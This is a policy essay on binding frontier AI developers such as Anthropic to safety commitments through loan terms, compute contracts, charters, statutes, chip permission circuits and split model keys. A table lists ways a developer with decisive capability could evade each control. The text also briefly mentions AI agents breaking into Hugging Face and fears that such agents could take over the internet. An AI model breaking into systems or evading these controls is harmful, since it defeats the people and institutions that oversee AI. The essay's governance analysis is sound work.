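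Broadcom agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the rent on a five-year, $125.2 billion lease of chips. Anthropic receives no cash, because each loan note replaces a rent payment. The interest rate is 9 percent, or 13 percent on notes issued during a "Breach Period", and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. Certain defaults could make a large part of the lease payable at once, and Anthropic might then be unable to pay it with notes.

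Some conditions protect Anthropic instead. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its data centre.

Anthropic blacked out large parts of these contracts, which American securities rules allow for private details that are not material to investors. The blacked-out parts could include a safety condition, but the redactions Rijo lists are prices, revenue targets and amounts of capacity. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, also concluded that the compute partners financing Anthropic's growth were not set up to hold back its next model.

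These contracts already include most of the terms that a safety condition would need: payment in instalments, measurable milestones, a higher interest rate after a breach, a cash deposit and early repayment. A lawyer could replace a revenue target with a requirement to complete an outside evaluation. Verifying safety is the harder problem, because an accountant can confirm Anthropic's revenue in a few weeks, but no one has an equally reliable way to confirm that a model is safe.

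### What a compute supplier can see

A compute supplier may be able to provide the evidence, since the developer's models run on its machines. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that compute suppliers protect models from theft, keep records of who uses their chips, verify certain facts about that use, and restrict customers who break the rules. Money-laundering law already requires banks to do something similar by checking customers' identities, keeping records and stopping suspicious payments.

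A supplier knows who is paying, how many chips the customer is using, and for how long. From basic technical data, it can probably also tell whether a large job is training a model or running one for users. That is enough to detect some broken promises. For example, a training job using 100,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, at about 40 percent of their maximum speed, would pass 10²⁶ operations in about a month. That is the threshold in the California and New York laws, so if the customer had reported no such model, the supplier would have good reason to ask why.

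A compute supplier cannot tell what data a developer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the developer's code and data. The developer has good reasons to refuse that access, especially to a cloud company that sells a competing model. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let developers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but this needs more research.

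Developers also use several suppliers, each of which sees only part of the work. Since 2024, training has become harder to distinguish from use, because developers now do much of their training by having a model produce huge numbers of answers and learn from the best ones. To a supplier, this can look a lot like serving customers. Developers with their own data centres have no outside supplier to monitor them, so Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover companies that supply themselves.

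A supplier can therefore stop a job within minutes but often can't tell whether it should. A good contract would leave that judgement to an evaluator with access to the model, and use the supplier's records to check what the developer tells the evaluator.

### A model term sheet

In a hypothetical deal, a group of banks lends a developer $10 billion for data centres, in four tranches of $2.5 billion, six months apart. The first two have only the usual financial conditions. The banks release the third only after an outside evaluator has tested the developer's newest model. The table sets out the safety terms, with illustrative numbers.

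| Clause | Draft terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer starts using, even internally, a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or one that scores at least 5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the last model tested. |
| Evidence | Within 7 days, the developer gives the evaluator the same access to the model that its own safety staff have. Every compute supplier sends the evaluator monthly records of chips used, hours run and broad type of work. |
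| Judge | At signing, both sides agree on five evaluators with no financial ties to either side or to a competitor. They draw one by lot for each model and pay it from a fund set aside at the start. |
| Notice | The evaluator reports within 45 days. If the developer has broken a term, the lender says which one, and the developer has 10 working days to put it right. |
| Remedy | Late evidence: interest rises by 1 percentage point until the evidence arrives. No completed evaluation: the third tranche waits. Failed test: the developer cannot spend the fourth tranche on training until it passes. False evidence: the lender can cancel the fourth tranche and demand repayment within 12 months. |
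| Appeal | Three arbitrators decide within 21 days, and the lender keeps the money until they do. If they find that the lender should have paid, it covers the developer's extra borrowing costs. |
| Change of control or supplier | Anyone who buys the loan, the chips or the developer must first accept these terms. The developer can move work only to suppliers that send the evaluator the same records. |

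The trigger covers internal use because a developer may run its best model for months before releasing it. It includes a test score as well as a compute threshold because a developer can make a model much more capable with fairly little extra training. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* distinguishes a governed pause from the June export order partly because a governed pause applies to building the next model, starts before release, and follows a rule that the developer accepted in advance.

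The third tranche depends on the evaluator finishing its tests, whatever the results. If $2.5 billion depended on a pass, the developer would have a strong reason to hide problems, and the evaluator would be under heavy pressure to overlook them. The results matter for the fourth tranche, which the lender still holds when the report arrives. Drawing the evaluator by lot stops the developer from choosing a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued risky securities could choose and pay the agencies that rated those securities, and many of the ratings proved far too generous.

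The developer needs protection too, because a slow evaluator could do it as much damage as a hostile one. If the evaluator misses its 45-day deadline through no fault of the developer, the lender should release the money.

The last clause addresses a problem that has already come up. On 26 October 2026 four financial firms announced $63 billion of financing for a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). If Broadcom had negotiated a safety condition with Anthropic, that condition would not automatically have bound the chips' new owner. The announcement mentions no limit on how Anthropic may use the chips, though a Bank of America executive said that "advancing AI responsibly" requires building computing infrastructure.

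### Whether the lender would withhold the money

The bargaining formula roughly estimates the concession that the third tranche could secure. If the developer has ample cash and a good reputation, it can borrow the $2.5 billion elsewhere. Suppose it pays two percentage points more in annual interest for five years, or $250 million in total. With a 0.9 chance that the banks' refusal stands, the developer's expected loss is $225 million. The banks lose perhaps $25 million in fees and interest before they find another borrower. The concession is then worth (225 − 25)/2 = $100 million.

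A developer that is short of cash has more to lose. Suppose it needs four months to find another lender and loses $300 million a month while builders stand idle. Its expected loss is 0.9 × $1.2 billion = $1.08 billion. But the banks have already lent it $5 billion. If withholding the third tranche raised the chance of bankruptcy by 5 percentage points, and the banks would recover half their money in a bankruptcy, withholding it would cost them another $125 million on average.

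A chip company that makes the same loan also risks losing the developer's next order, which might be worth $500 million in profit.

| Lender | Developer | Developer's expected loss | Lender's cost | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Ample cash | $225m | $25m | $100m |
| Banks | Short of cash | $1,080m | $150m | $465m |
| Chip company | Ample cash | $225m | $525m | none |
| Chip company | Short of cash | $1,080m | $650m | $215m |

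If an outside evaluation cost the developer $50 million in staff time and delay, the banks could get the developer to agree to one in either case. A 90-day halt in training might cost billions, and no lender in the table could get the developer to agree to that. A loan agreement also binds only one developer, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that it will accept evaluators inside the company but will slow down only if its competitors do too. A lender would therefore probably do better to ask for evaluation than for delay.

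The chip company's weak position matters because Google, Amazon and Broadcom all finance Anthropic and sell it compute. Safety terms would be easiest to add to their contracts, but these companies would lose more than a bank would by enforcing them. Anthropic expects to become Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027.

Threatening to withhold money also works poorly if the borrower is too weak. If withholding the money raised the chance of bankruptcy by 40 percentage points instead of 5, the banks' cost would rise to about $1 billion and the concession would fall to less than $30 million. The threat works best on a developer that badly needs the money but could survive a few months without it.

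Anthropic has roughly $249 billion available after its listing, which puts it in a stronger position than any developer in the table. It could pay for the data centre itself, without the bank's money.

Smaller companies that build data centres for developers may be easier to influence. On 25 October Elon Musk wrote that lenders had "almost entirely shut off" money to companies without substantial income from other businesses. He exaggerated, or at least there were exceptions, since the $63 billion deal for Anthropic's chips came the next day. But that deal had the support of Broadcom and some of the world's largest financial firms. A small builder with one tenant might accept a condition that the tenant allow outside evaluation, and the tenant would have to agree if it wanted the building.

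A lender may give in even when the numbers are in its favour. This is less likely with a conditional tranche than with an ordinary threat, because the lender doesn't have to do anything. If there is no evaluation, the lender does not pay, and the developer has to ask for an exception. This also removes most of the time needed to act, since the developer is the one harmed by any delay.

But banks often grant exceptions to good customers. One solution is to require the consent of a small co-lender, such as a foundation that provides $200 million of the $10 billion. It would bear 2 percent of the banks' $150 million cost in the second row of the table, or about $3 million, so it could afford to refuse.

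A cloud company could apply similar terms to compute, with blocks of new chips in place of tranches. It should withhold the next block but leave the existing chips running, because cutting those off would harm the developer's customers and might break other contracts. Sean points out that Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft fall due only as those companies hand over capacity, so a supplier that withheld chips would also go without payment for them. It would lose less if another customer had already agreed to take the chips.

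### Musk's "harm humanity" condition

The best-known safety condition on a compute deal is a bad one. When SpaceXAI leased the Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic in May 2026, Musk wrote on X that his company could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". He also said he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff and was impressed.

Musk did not say how much harm, or what kind, would count as harming humanity. If a criminal used Claude to break into a hospital's computers, a strict reader might say that Anthropic's AI had harmed humanity, while someone else might say that only a catastrophe counts. The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had a similar flaw.

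Musk also did not say who would decide whether Anthropic had done harm. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk himself would, and calls this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic. Musk runs a competing AI developer, so he could gain from such a finding. Even if he were sincere, Anthropic's customers would have trouble believing it.

The condition may not be binding. It was missing from the press release, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, could not establish whether it was in the contract. Neither could Hajdari, in *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'*. If it exists only as a post on X, a court would be unlikely to let SpaceXAI break a lease over it. The 90-day notice period gives Musk a much more reliable way to take the chips back from early 2027, without having to give a reason.

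A party can also use a vague condition as a pretext for seeking better terms. The publisher in Klein and colleagues' example looked for an excuse to pay less for the printing press, and a landlord with an undefined right to end a lease could use it to demand more rent. But Musk has little reason to leave the chips idle. An analyst quoted by Roytburg estimated in May that the original lease would bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year, and that most of this would be profit because the data centre was already built.

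A usable version would let SpaceXAI suspend Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 for a named model if an evaluator that neither company controls found that the model had failed an agreed test and that Anthropic had kept running it there. Anthropic could appeal, and would regain use of the chips once it withdrew or repaired the model. This condition is much narrower than harm to humanity, but both companies would know what it meant.

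### Duties to shareholders and beneficiaries

Company directors and fund managers look after other people's money, which limits what they can give up for safety. Anthropic's directors have more freedom than most of its backers because the company is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must also consider the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Its directors can therefore justify accepting an expensive safety condition, although the law does not require them to accept any particular one.

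Google's and Amazon's directors have to justify such a condition to ordinary shareholders. Courts usually defer to directors, so a plausible business reason should be enough. Google could point to its roughly $180 billion stake in Anthropic. If outside evaluation reduced by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would halve Anthropic's value, it would be worth about $900 million to Google. The directors should record this kind of calculation when they approve the deal, because it will be much less convincing if they produce it after a lawsuit.

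Pension trustees usually have less freedom, since they must act in the financial interest of the fund's members. They can also argue that a condition protects their investment, and if the fund owns shares in thousands of companies, they can add that a major AI accident might hurt all of them. They would find it harder to defend a condition that benefited only people outside the fund. A charitable foundation could easily defend such a condition if it fitted the foundation's purpose.

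A lender must also avoid running the borrower, because American courts sometimes hold a lender liable for harm it caused by taking control of a company, or make it wait behind other creditors if the company goes bankrupt. The model term sheet lets the banks withhold money but not decide how to train an AI model.

### Competition law

Safety terms raise competition problems when the supplier also sells AI. A cloud company could demand slow and costly tests from a rival developer and require nothing of its own laboratory. It could also use the monthly compute records to tell when the rival was about to finish a new model. American and British competition authorities had begun looking at partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers by the time Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024. The British authority ended its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025 because it found that Microsoft's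 influence over OpenAI had not become control. If a safety clause gave a supplier a veto over most of a developer's decisions, an authority could conclude that the supplier did control the developer.

Heim and colleagues expect oversight by compute suppliers to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would apply only to the very few companies running jobs that cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Small start-ups would mostly be unaffected, but the companies subject to oversight are the ones whose rivalry matters most at the frontier.

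A supplier can reduce the risk by setting the same conditions for every customer above a certain size, including its own AI division. It should send compute records straight to the evaluator and keep them from employees who build competing models. The clause on changing suppliers must leave the developer free to move to any company that will provide the same records. If the clause left only one possible supplier in practice, a court could treat it as an exclusive contract presented as a safety measure.

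## Keeping commitments in force after the leverage is gone

A contract can state exactly what a developer must do, but outsiders also need a reason to expect the developer to comply once it no longer needs them. AI developers have made many public promises. They have mostly kept the ones that continued to require little sacrifice, but have changed or abandoned several that began to require a lot.

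### What happened to earlier promises

When OpenAI created its for-profit business in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, after investors had made a restructuring a condition of billions of dollars in funding, as eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports. The nonprofit instead holds shares then worth about $130 billion, and will get more if the company reaches a certain valuation, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025).

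The nonprofit gains from this exchange if OpenAI does moderately well, but loses heavily if OpenAI becomes dominant. Suppose the capped claims totaled $1 trillion (an invented figure). If the company eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $260 billion from its 26 percent stake, whereas under the cap it would have received nothing. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $1.3 trillion from its stake instead of $4 trillion under the cap.

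In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to its new Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. Less than a year later it disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised compute and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One person cited by Quartz said OpenAI had not made clear whether it meant 20 percent every year for four years or 5 percent a year. Altman later described the pledge as covering safety work across the whole company.

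Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, it would soon have meant little. If a developer's compute quadruples every year, 20 percent of today's compute is 5 percent of next year's and just over 1 percent of the following year's.

Anthropic's main safety promise is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it first published in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the policy defined levels of AI capability and the protections that each level required. If Anthropic's models outgrew its protections, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the wording quoted by PC Gamer. By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions. Anthropic (2026) lists the changes, which include these:

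- **October 2024:** Anthropic admitted several shortfalls, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six.
- **May 2025:** It narrowed a security standard so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released its first model under that standard.
- **February 2026:** It rewrote the whole policy, dropped the commitment to pause, and promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.
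- **April 2026:** It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of those reports and approve the reviewers.

Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the February change. Supporters of the new policy also say some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word.

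Anthropic has kept some of its newer promises. It met its goal of building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards about three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Nine months after giving up its commitment to pause, it also chose to delay its next model by six weeks, and Amodei may extend that delay in January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). But Anthropic chose the safety goal, judged whether it had met it, and alone decides how long to delay the model.

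The broadest study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers eight commitments that companies made starting in 2023. It divided them into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had done what it promised. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

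These scores measure what companies disclosed by the end of 2024, so a company that protected its weights well but kept the details secret would also score zero. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to the agreement's vague wording and its lack of a system for checking compliance.

A promise is worth more if the developer needs someone else's agreement to change it. OpenAI could reinterpret its compute pledge, and Anthropic could rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), without any outsider's consent, and outsiders got nothing in return. But to remove its profit cap, OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general, who made it keep the nonprofit in control.

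### Payment in advance

The simplest protection is to make the developer deliver before the leverage disappears. In the earlier invented example, the cloud company could count on only the first $1.1 billion of its $3.3 billion, so it would have done better to accept $2 billion at signing.

Advance payment can also make a promise like the Windfall Clause, under which a developer would donate part of any enormous future profits, more reliable. The developer could give an independent foundation shares now, along with rights to more if the company's value passes certain levels. The foundation would then own part of the company before the profits arrived and would not have to ask for a donation. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar arrangement.

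The recipient has to be independent of the developer. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares, worth about $65 billion at its listing valuation, to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholder approval. The fund can receive another 2 percent for each 50 percent rise in the company's value, but only if the board agrees. The money may do a great deal of good, but Anthropic will still control it, since *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) states that the company will wholly own the fund.

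Shares and cash protect against different dangers. Shares become more valuable as the developer grows, but they are worthless if it stops respecting its shareholders' rights. Cash does not grow with the developer, but the developer can't take it back once a recipient has spent it on vaccines or stronger computer security.

### Deposits that the developer can lose

A promise about future conduct, such as waiting before using a new model, can't be delivered in advance. The developer can instead place money or shares with a custodian, such as a bank, under instructions that neither the developer nor the outsider who demanded the promise can change alone. A named evaluator checks whether the developer keeps its promise. If it does, the custodian eventually returns the deposit; otherwise, the custodian gives it to a charity chosen at the start. The deposit should not go to the outsider, who would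 then gain from a false accusation.

The deposit works if the developer expects to lose more by breaking the promise than it would gain:

chance of being caught × deposit > gain from breaking the promise.

If skipping a 60-day wait would be worth $3 billion to the developer and the evaluator has a 60 percent chance of noticing, the deposit must exceed $5 billion, or about 0.4 percent of Anthropic's listing valuation.

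An honest developer gets its deposit back, so a deposit costs it far less than a payment of the same size. If the custodian invests the $5 billion at a return one percentage point lower than the developer could earn, the developer loses $50 million a year. The developer could also lose the deposit unfairly, so it will want a right of appeal. METR and Anthropic disagreed in 2026 about whether models had crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds, which suggests that honest disputes over a breach will be common.

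The gain from breaking a promise is likely to rise as AI improves. A deposit of shares becomes more valuable as the developer does, so it may keep up with that gain for a while, but no deposit would be large enough if breaking the promise gave the developer decisive capability.

### Outsiders who can sue or withhold consent

Courts usually hear a case only from someone with standing, the legal right to bring it, and most people have no standing to sue a developer for breaking a public promise. OpenAI is unusual because Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

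A contract can give a similar right to other bodies by naming them as beneficiaries who may enforce it. It should name several separately funded bodies, because one attorney general may lose interest or be voted out. A lawsuit also needs evidence, so these bodies should have a right to the evaluators' reports.

A charter lock would make some breaches unlawful. The developer lists its most important commitments in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company, and gives an outside body a special share with a veto over changes to them. OpenAI's agreement with Delaware is weaker because it gives the attorney general a right to advance notice of significant governance changes, but no veto. Definitions can also weaken a lock. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* notes that most of the OpenAI company's directors must be independent, but the company's own board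 decides who counts as independent.

A developer might get around a charter lock without changing the charter. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to stop sales in Israeli settlements, and the next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that would keep selling there. The board sued, but a judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled. A developer could similarly sell its best model to a new company with no such commitments. The lock should therefore also require the outside body's consent for mergers, large sales or licences of technology, and a move to another state.

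A statute is harder to escape because the developer cannot amend it and the state pays to enforce it. It would also remove Anthropic's stated reason for abandoning its commitment to pause, since competitors would have to pause too. But legislators can repeal or weaken a law, and a very rich developer can spend heavily on lobbying them.

### Chips that need permission to run

Technical controls could stop a developer without a lawsuit. An AI chip could contain a small secure circuit that lets the chip run only with a valid permission. A regulator would issue each permission for a particular chip and a limited period, such as 30 days, and sign it with a secret key. The chip would check the signature, and would stop or slow down if the permission expired before a new one arrived.

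With such a chip, refusing to renew permissions would hurt a developer within 30 days, whereas refusing to sell new chips takes 9 to 18 months. The chips would also stop if officials hesitated, because somebody would have to decide to let them continue.

Existing chips would not have the circuit. If the world's stock of chips doubled every nine months and all new chips had the circuit, the new chips would make up half the stock after nine months and three quarters after eighteen. A developer could still use its older chips for the work it wanted to hide.

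The developer might also steal the signing key, alter the chips or design its own without the circuit. AI makes some of these attacks easier. If the permissions relied on an encryption method that a developer's model could break, the developer could forge them. After the flaws that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found, the regulator should use the newer federal standards and be able to replace the method later. (Whoever held the key could also abuse it, a danger that the next section takes up for leverage in general.)

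### Models that several parties must unlock

A developer could also encrypt a model's weights and divide the key among several parties. One method treats the key as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and gives each party a different point on the line. Any two parties can combine their points to find the line, and therefore the key, but one point alone reveals nothing about the key because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. With a parabola instead of a line, three parties would have to cooperate.

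Dividing the key is easier than protecting the weights. If the parties unlocked the weights on an ordinary computer, the developer could copy them and never need permission again. The weights must therefore stay inside secure hardware that runs the model without releasing them. The hardware must also encrypt them during training, before anyone at the developer can make a copy. Even then, a developer with enough chips could train another model.

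### What would work against decisive capability

Most of these devices need someone outside the developer who is still strong enough to act.

| Device | What it relies on | How a developer with decisive capability could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash already spent | Nothing further | It could not recover the money, but might not need it |
| Shares already transferred | Company law | Move profits elsewhere or ignore shareholders |
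| Deposit | An honest custodian and a developer that still needs money | Accept the loss |
| Right to sue | Courts and a willing plaintiff | Ignore the judgment |
| Charter lock | Courts, and staff who follow the charter | Move the work to a new company |
| Statute | Legislators, officials and police | Win repeal or resist enforcement |
| Chip permissions | Secure chips and a secret key | Forge permissions or make its own chips |
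| Divided model key | Independent key holders and no spare copies | Train another model |
| Staff and models that refuse | Their values, and the developer's need for their work | Replace the staff and retrain the models |

Staff and models could continue to restrain a developer's leaders after outsiders have lost their leverage. If, while its promise is still easy to keep, the developer trains its models to refuse to remove safeguards secretly, a leader who later wanted the safeguards gone would have to find staff or older models that would help. The models should accept changes made through an agreed approval process, because otherwise nobody could correct mistakes in their training.

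A promise can also influence who joins a company. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those recruits might resist if Anthropic abandoned the practice. The company also has a policy that bars retaliation against employees who report breaches of the RSP.

Employees have limited power, though. The two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI's unmet pledge of compute to the team became public soon afterwards, but the team still did not get the compute. Staff will also lose influence as AI takes over their work, so the models' own refusals will matter more.

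### Whether anything can bind the strongest party

A sceptic would say that none of this matters in the end, because contracts, charters and statutes all depend on courts, and courts depend on officials who can enforce their orders. A developer that can defy those officials can also ignore its promises, however well written, and could probably get around technical controls too.

This is right about a developer that already has decisive capability, but power rarely shifts all at once. In the invented ten-year climb, the government can still act for nearly four years after private suppliers have lost their leverage. During that time, a court could enforce a promise that a supplier had won earlier but could no longer win. In the one-year jump, that period lasts only about two months, so these legal devices would add little.

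Early breaches can also warn others. A developer that has to file monthly reports and renew its chips' permissions would probably have to miss a report or a renewal before it could escape its other obligations, and governments might still have time to respond. The warning is useful only if they have decided in advance what to do. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, outsiders had not agreed on a response, and in November investors paid more for its shares than it had planned to charge. A better agreement would treat any weakening of a promise without outside consent as a breach and state the consequence.

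A patient developer might keep every promise until it no longer had to, so outsiders would get no warning from its good record. The most useful protections would then be the ones already inside the company: employees who would refuse to help break those promises, and models trained to refuse as well.

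## Acting together, and the misuse of leverage

A supplier that demands outside testing may lose the order to a competitor that doesn't. This may be one reason none of the reported conditions in Anthropic's contracts requires outside testing of its models. Suppliers could avoid this problem by acting together, but competition law limits what they can agree to. A group strong enough to control a developer could also misuse that power.

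### Why suppliers undercut each other

Suppose two cloud companies, A and B, are each about to sell a developer new capacity at a profit of $1bn. Both would like the developer to accept outside testing, because a serious AI accident would hurt them too. Testing all the new capacity would be worth $0.4bn to each company.

If only one company demands testing, the developer moves half of that company's order to its competitor. The company that made the demand then earns $0.5bn and its competitor earns $1.5bn. The testing covers only a quarter of the new capacity, so it is worth $0.1bn to each company. The table gives A's total first, then B's.

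| | B demands testing | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands testing** | $1.4bn, $1.4bn | $0.6bn, $1.6bn |
| **A does not** | $1.6bn, $0.6bn | $1.0bn, $1.0bn |

A gains by not demanding testing, whatever B does. It gets $1.6bn instead of $1.4bn if B demands testing, and $1.0bn instead of $0.6bn if B doesn't. B is in the same position. The result is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither demands testing and each gets $1.0bn, though each would have got $1.4bn if both had demanded it.

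A law can solve the problem by fining any company that sells capacity without requiring testing. If officials catch every breach, a fine above $0.4bn makes it worthwhile for A to require testing, whatever B does. If they catch only half, the fine has to exceed $0.8bn.

A shared standard can work with a smaller penalty. Suppose government agencies refuse to buy from cloud companies that ignore the standard, costing each one $0.3bn. A now does better by following the standard if B follows it ($1.4bn against $1.3bn), but not if B ignores it ($0.6bn against $0.7bn). The standard works only if each company expects the other to follow it. A standard with no penalty doesn't change either company's payoffs. The White House Accord is voluntary. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the chip company Nvidia signed it alongside five developers.

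The companies could also sign a pledge that takes effect only when both have signed. A can then sign without risking the $0.6bn outcome, because it isn't bound until B signs. Once both have signed, A could still gain $0.2bn by breaking the pledge, so each company should put down a deposit larger than that.

With more suppliers, someone has to decide how many must sign before the pledge takes effect. If every supplier must sign, any one of them can block it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs 44 named countries to ratify it, and it has never come into force. If the pledge needs only most suppliers, those that stay out can take the others' business. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals dealt with this by taking effect only once countries that accounted for two thirds of the world's use of them had joined, and by restricting trade with countries that had not.

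### The joint slowdown of September 2026

Developers have the same problem when they consider slowing down. Anthropic's position is that it will limit its pace only if its competitors do too. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop" by using AI to build better AI. The company has since delayed a model by six weeks, so it will accept some delay alone.

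On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a coordinated slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a group of AI agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

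These endorsements are weak evidence that any of the companies would slow down. A company gives up nothing by supporting a joint limit until the limit constrains it. Altman agreed to match only the use of evaluators, which barely slows a developer. Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. But OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026).

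Anthropic could test its rivals' sincerity by publishing a conditional pledge. It would state how long each developer must wait before using a new model for AI research, which companies must sign before the pledge takes effect, and who checks compliance. Altman and Musk would find it awkward to refuse after supporting the idea publicly. An outsider that deals with every developer, such as a government or a chip maker, could also impose the same wait on all of them.

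### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, automatically. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it.

Safety may not count as one of those benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on price competition between members by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition. Another warns that industries have often used safety as a pretext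 for anticompetitive standards.

The Chamber asked its experts about developers, but the same law covers suppliers and investors. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Joint action | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers ask Congress for a law | Very low | The First Amendment protects lobbying |
| Banks put a safety term in a loan they make together | Low | They are jointly offering one loan |
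| An open standards body writes a test, and each supplier decides alone whether to require it | Low to medium | The rule of reason usually applies |
| Shareholders agree to make several developers slow down | High | The agreement could reduce competition between the developers |
| Cloud companies agree to refuse capacity to developers that fail a test | High | A court could call it a group boycott |

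Investors who use their leverage over competing companies can face lawsuits. In 2024 Texas and other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the firms had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal production. A judge let most of the case go ahead in August 2025.

A conditional pledge can be evidence of an illegal agreement. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers to restrict their sales to discount warehouse clubs, and each agreed on condition that its competitors did the same. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that these agreements amounted to a conspiracy among the toy makers, and an appeals court upheld the finding in 2000. A chip maker could face a similar claim if it promised each developer that rival developers would accept the same wait.

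Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, which is harder than showing that four executives held similar opinions.

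Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow some safety conversations between competitors. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Companies have even less chance of an exemption in Europe, because the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin notes.

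Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate on safety than this dispute suggests. For example, they can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. Several of the Chamber's experts favour this route, but the letter would not stop private lawsuits like the subscribers' case. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence.

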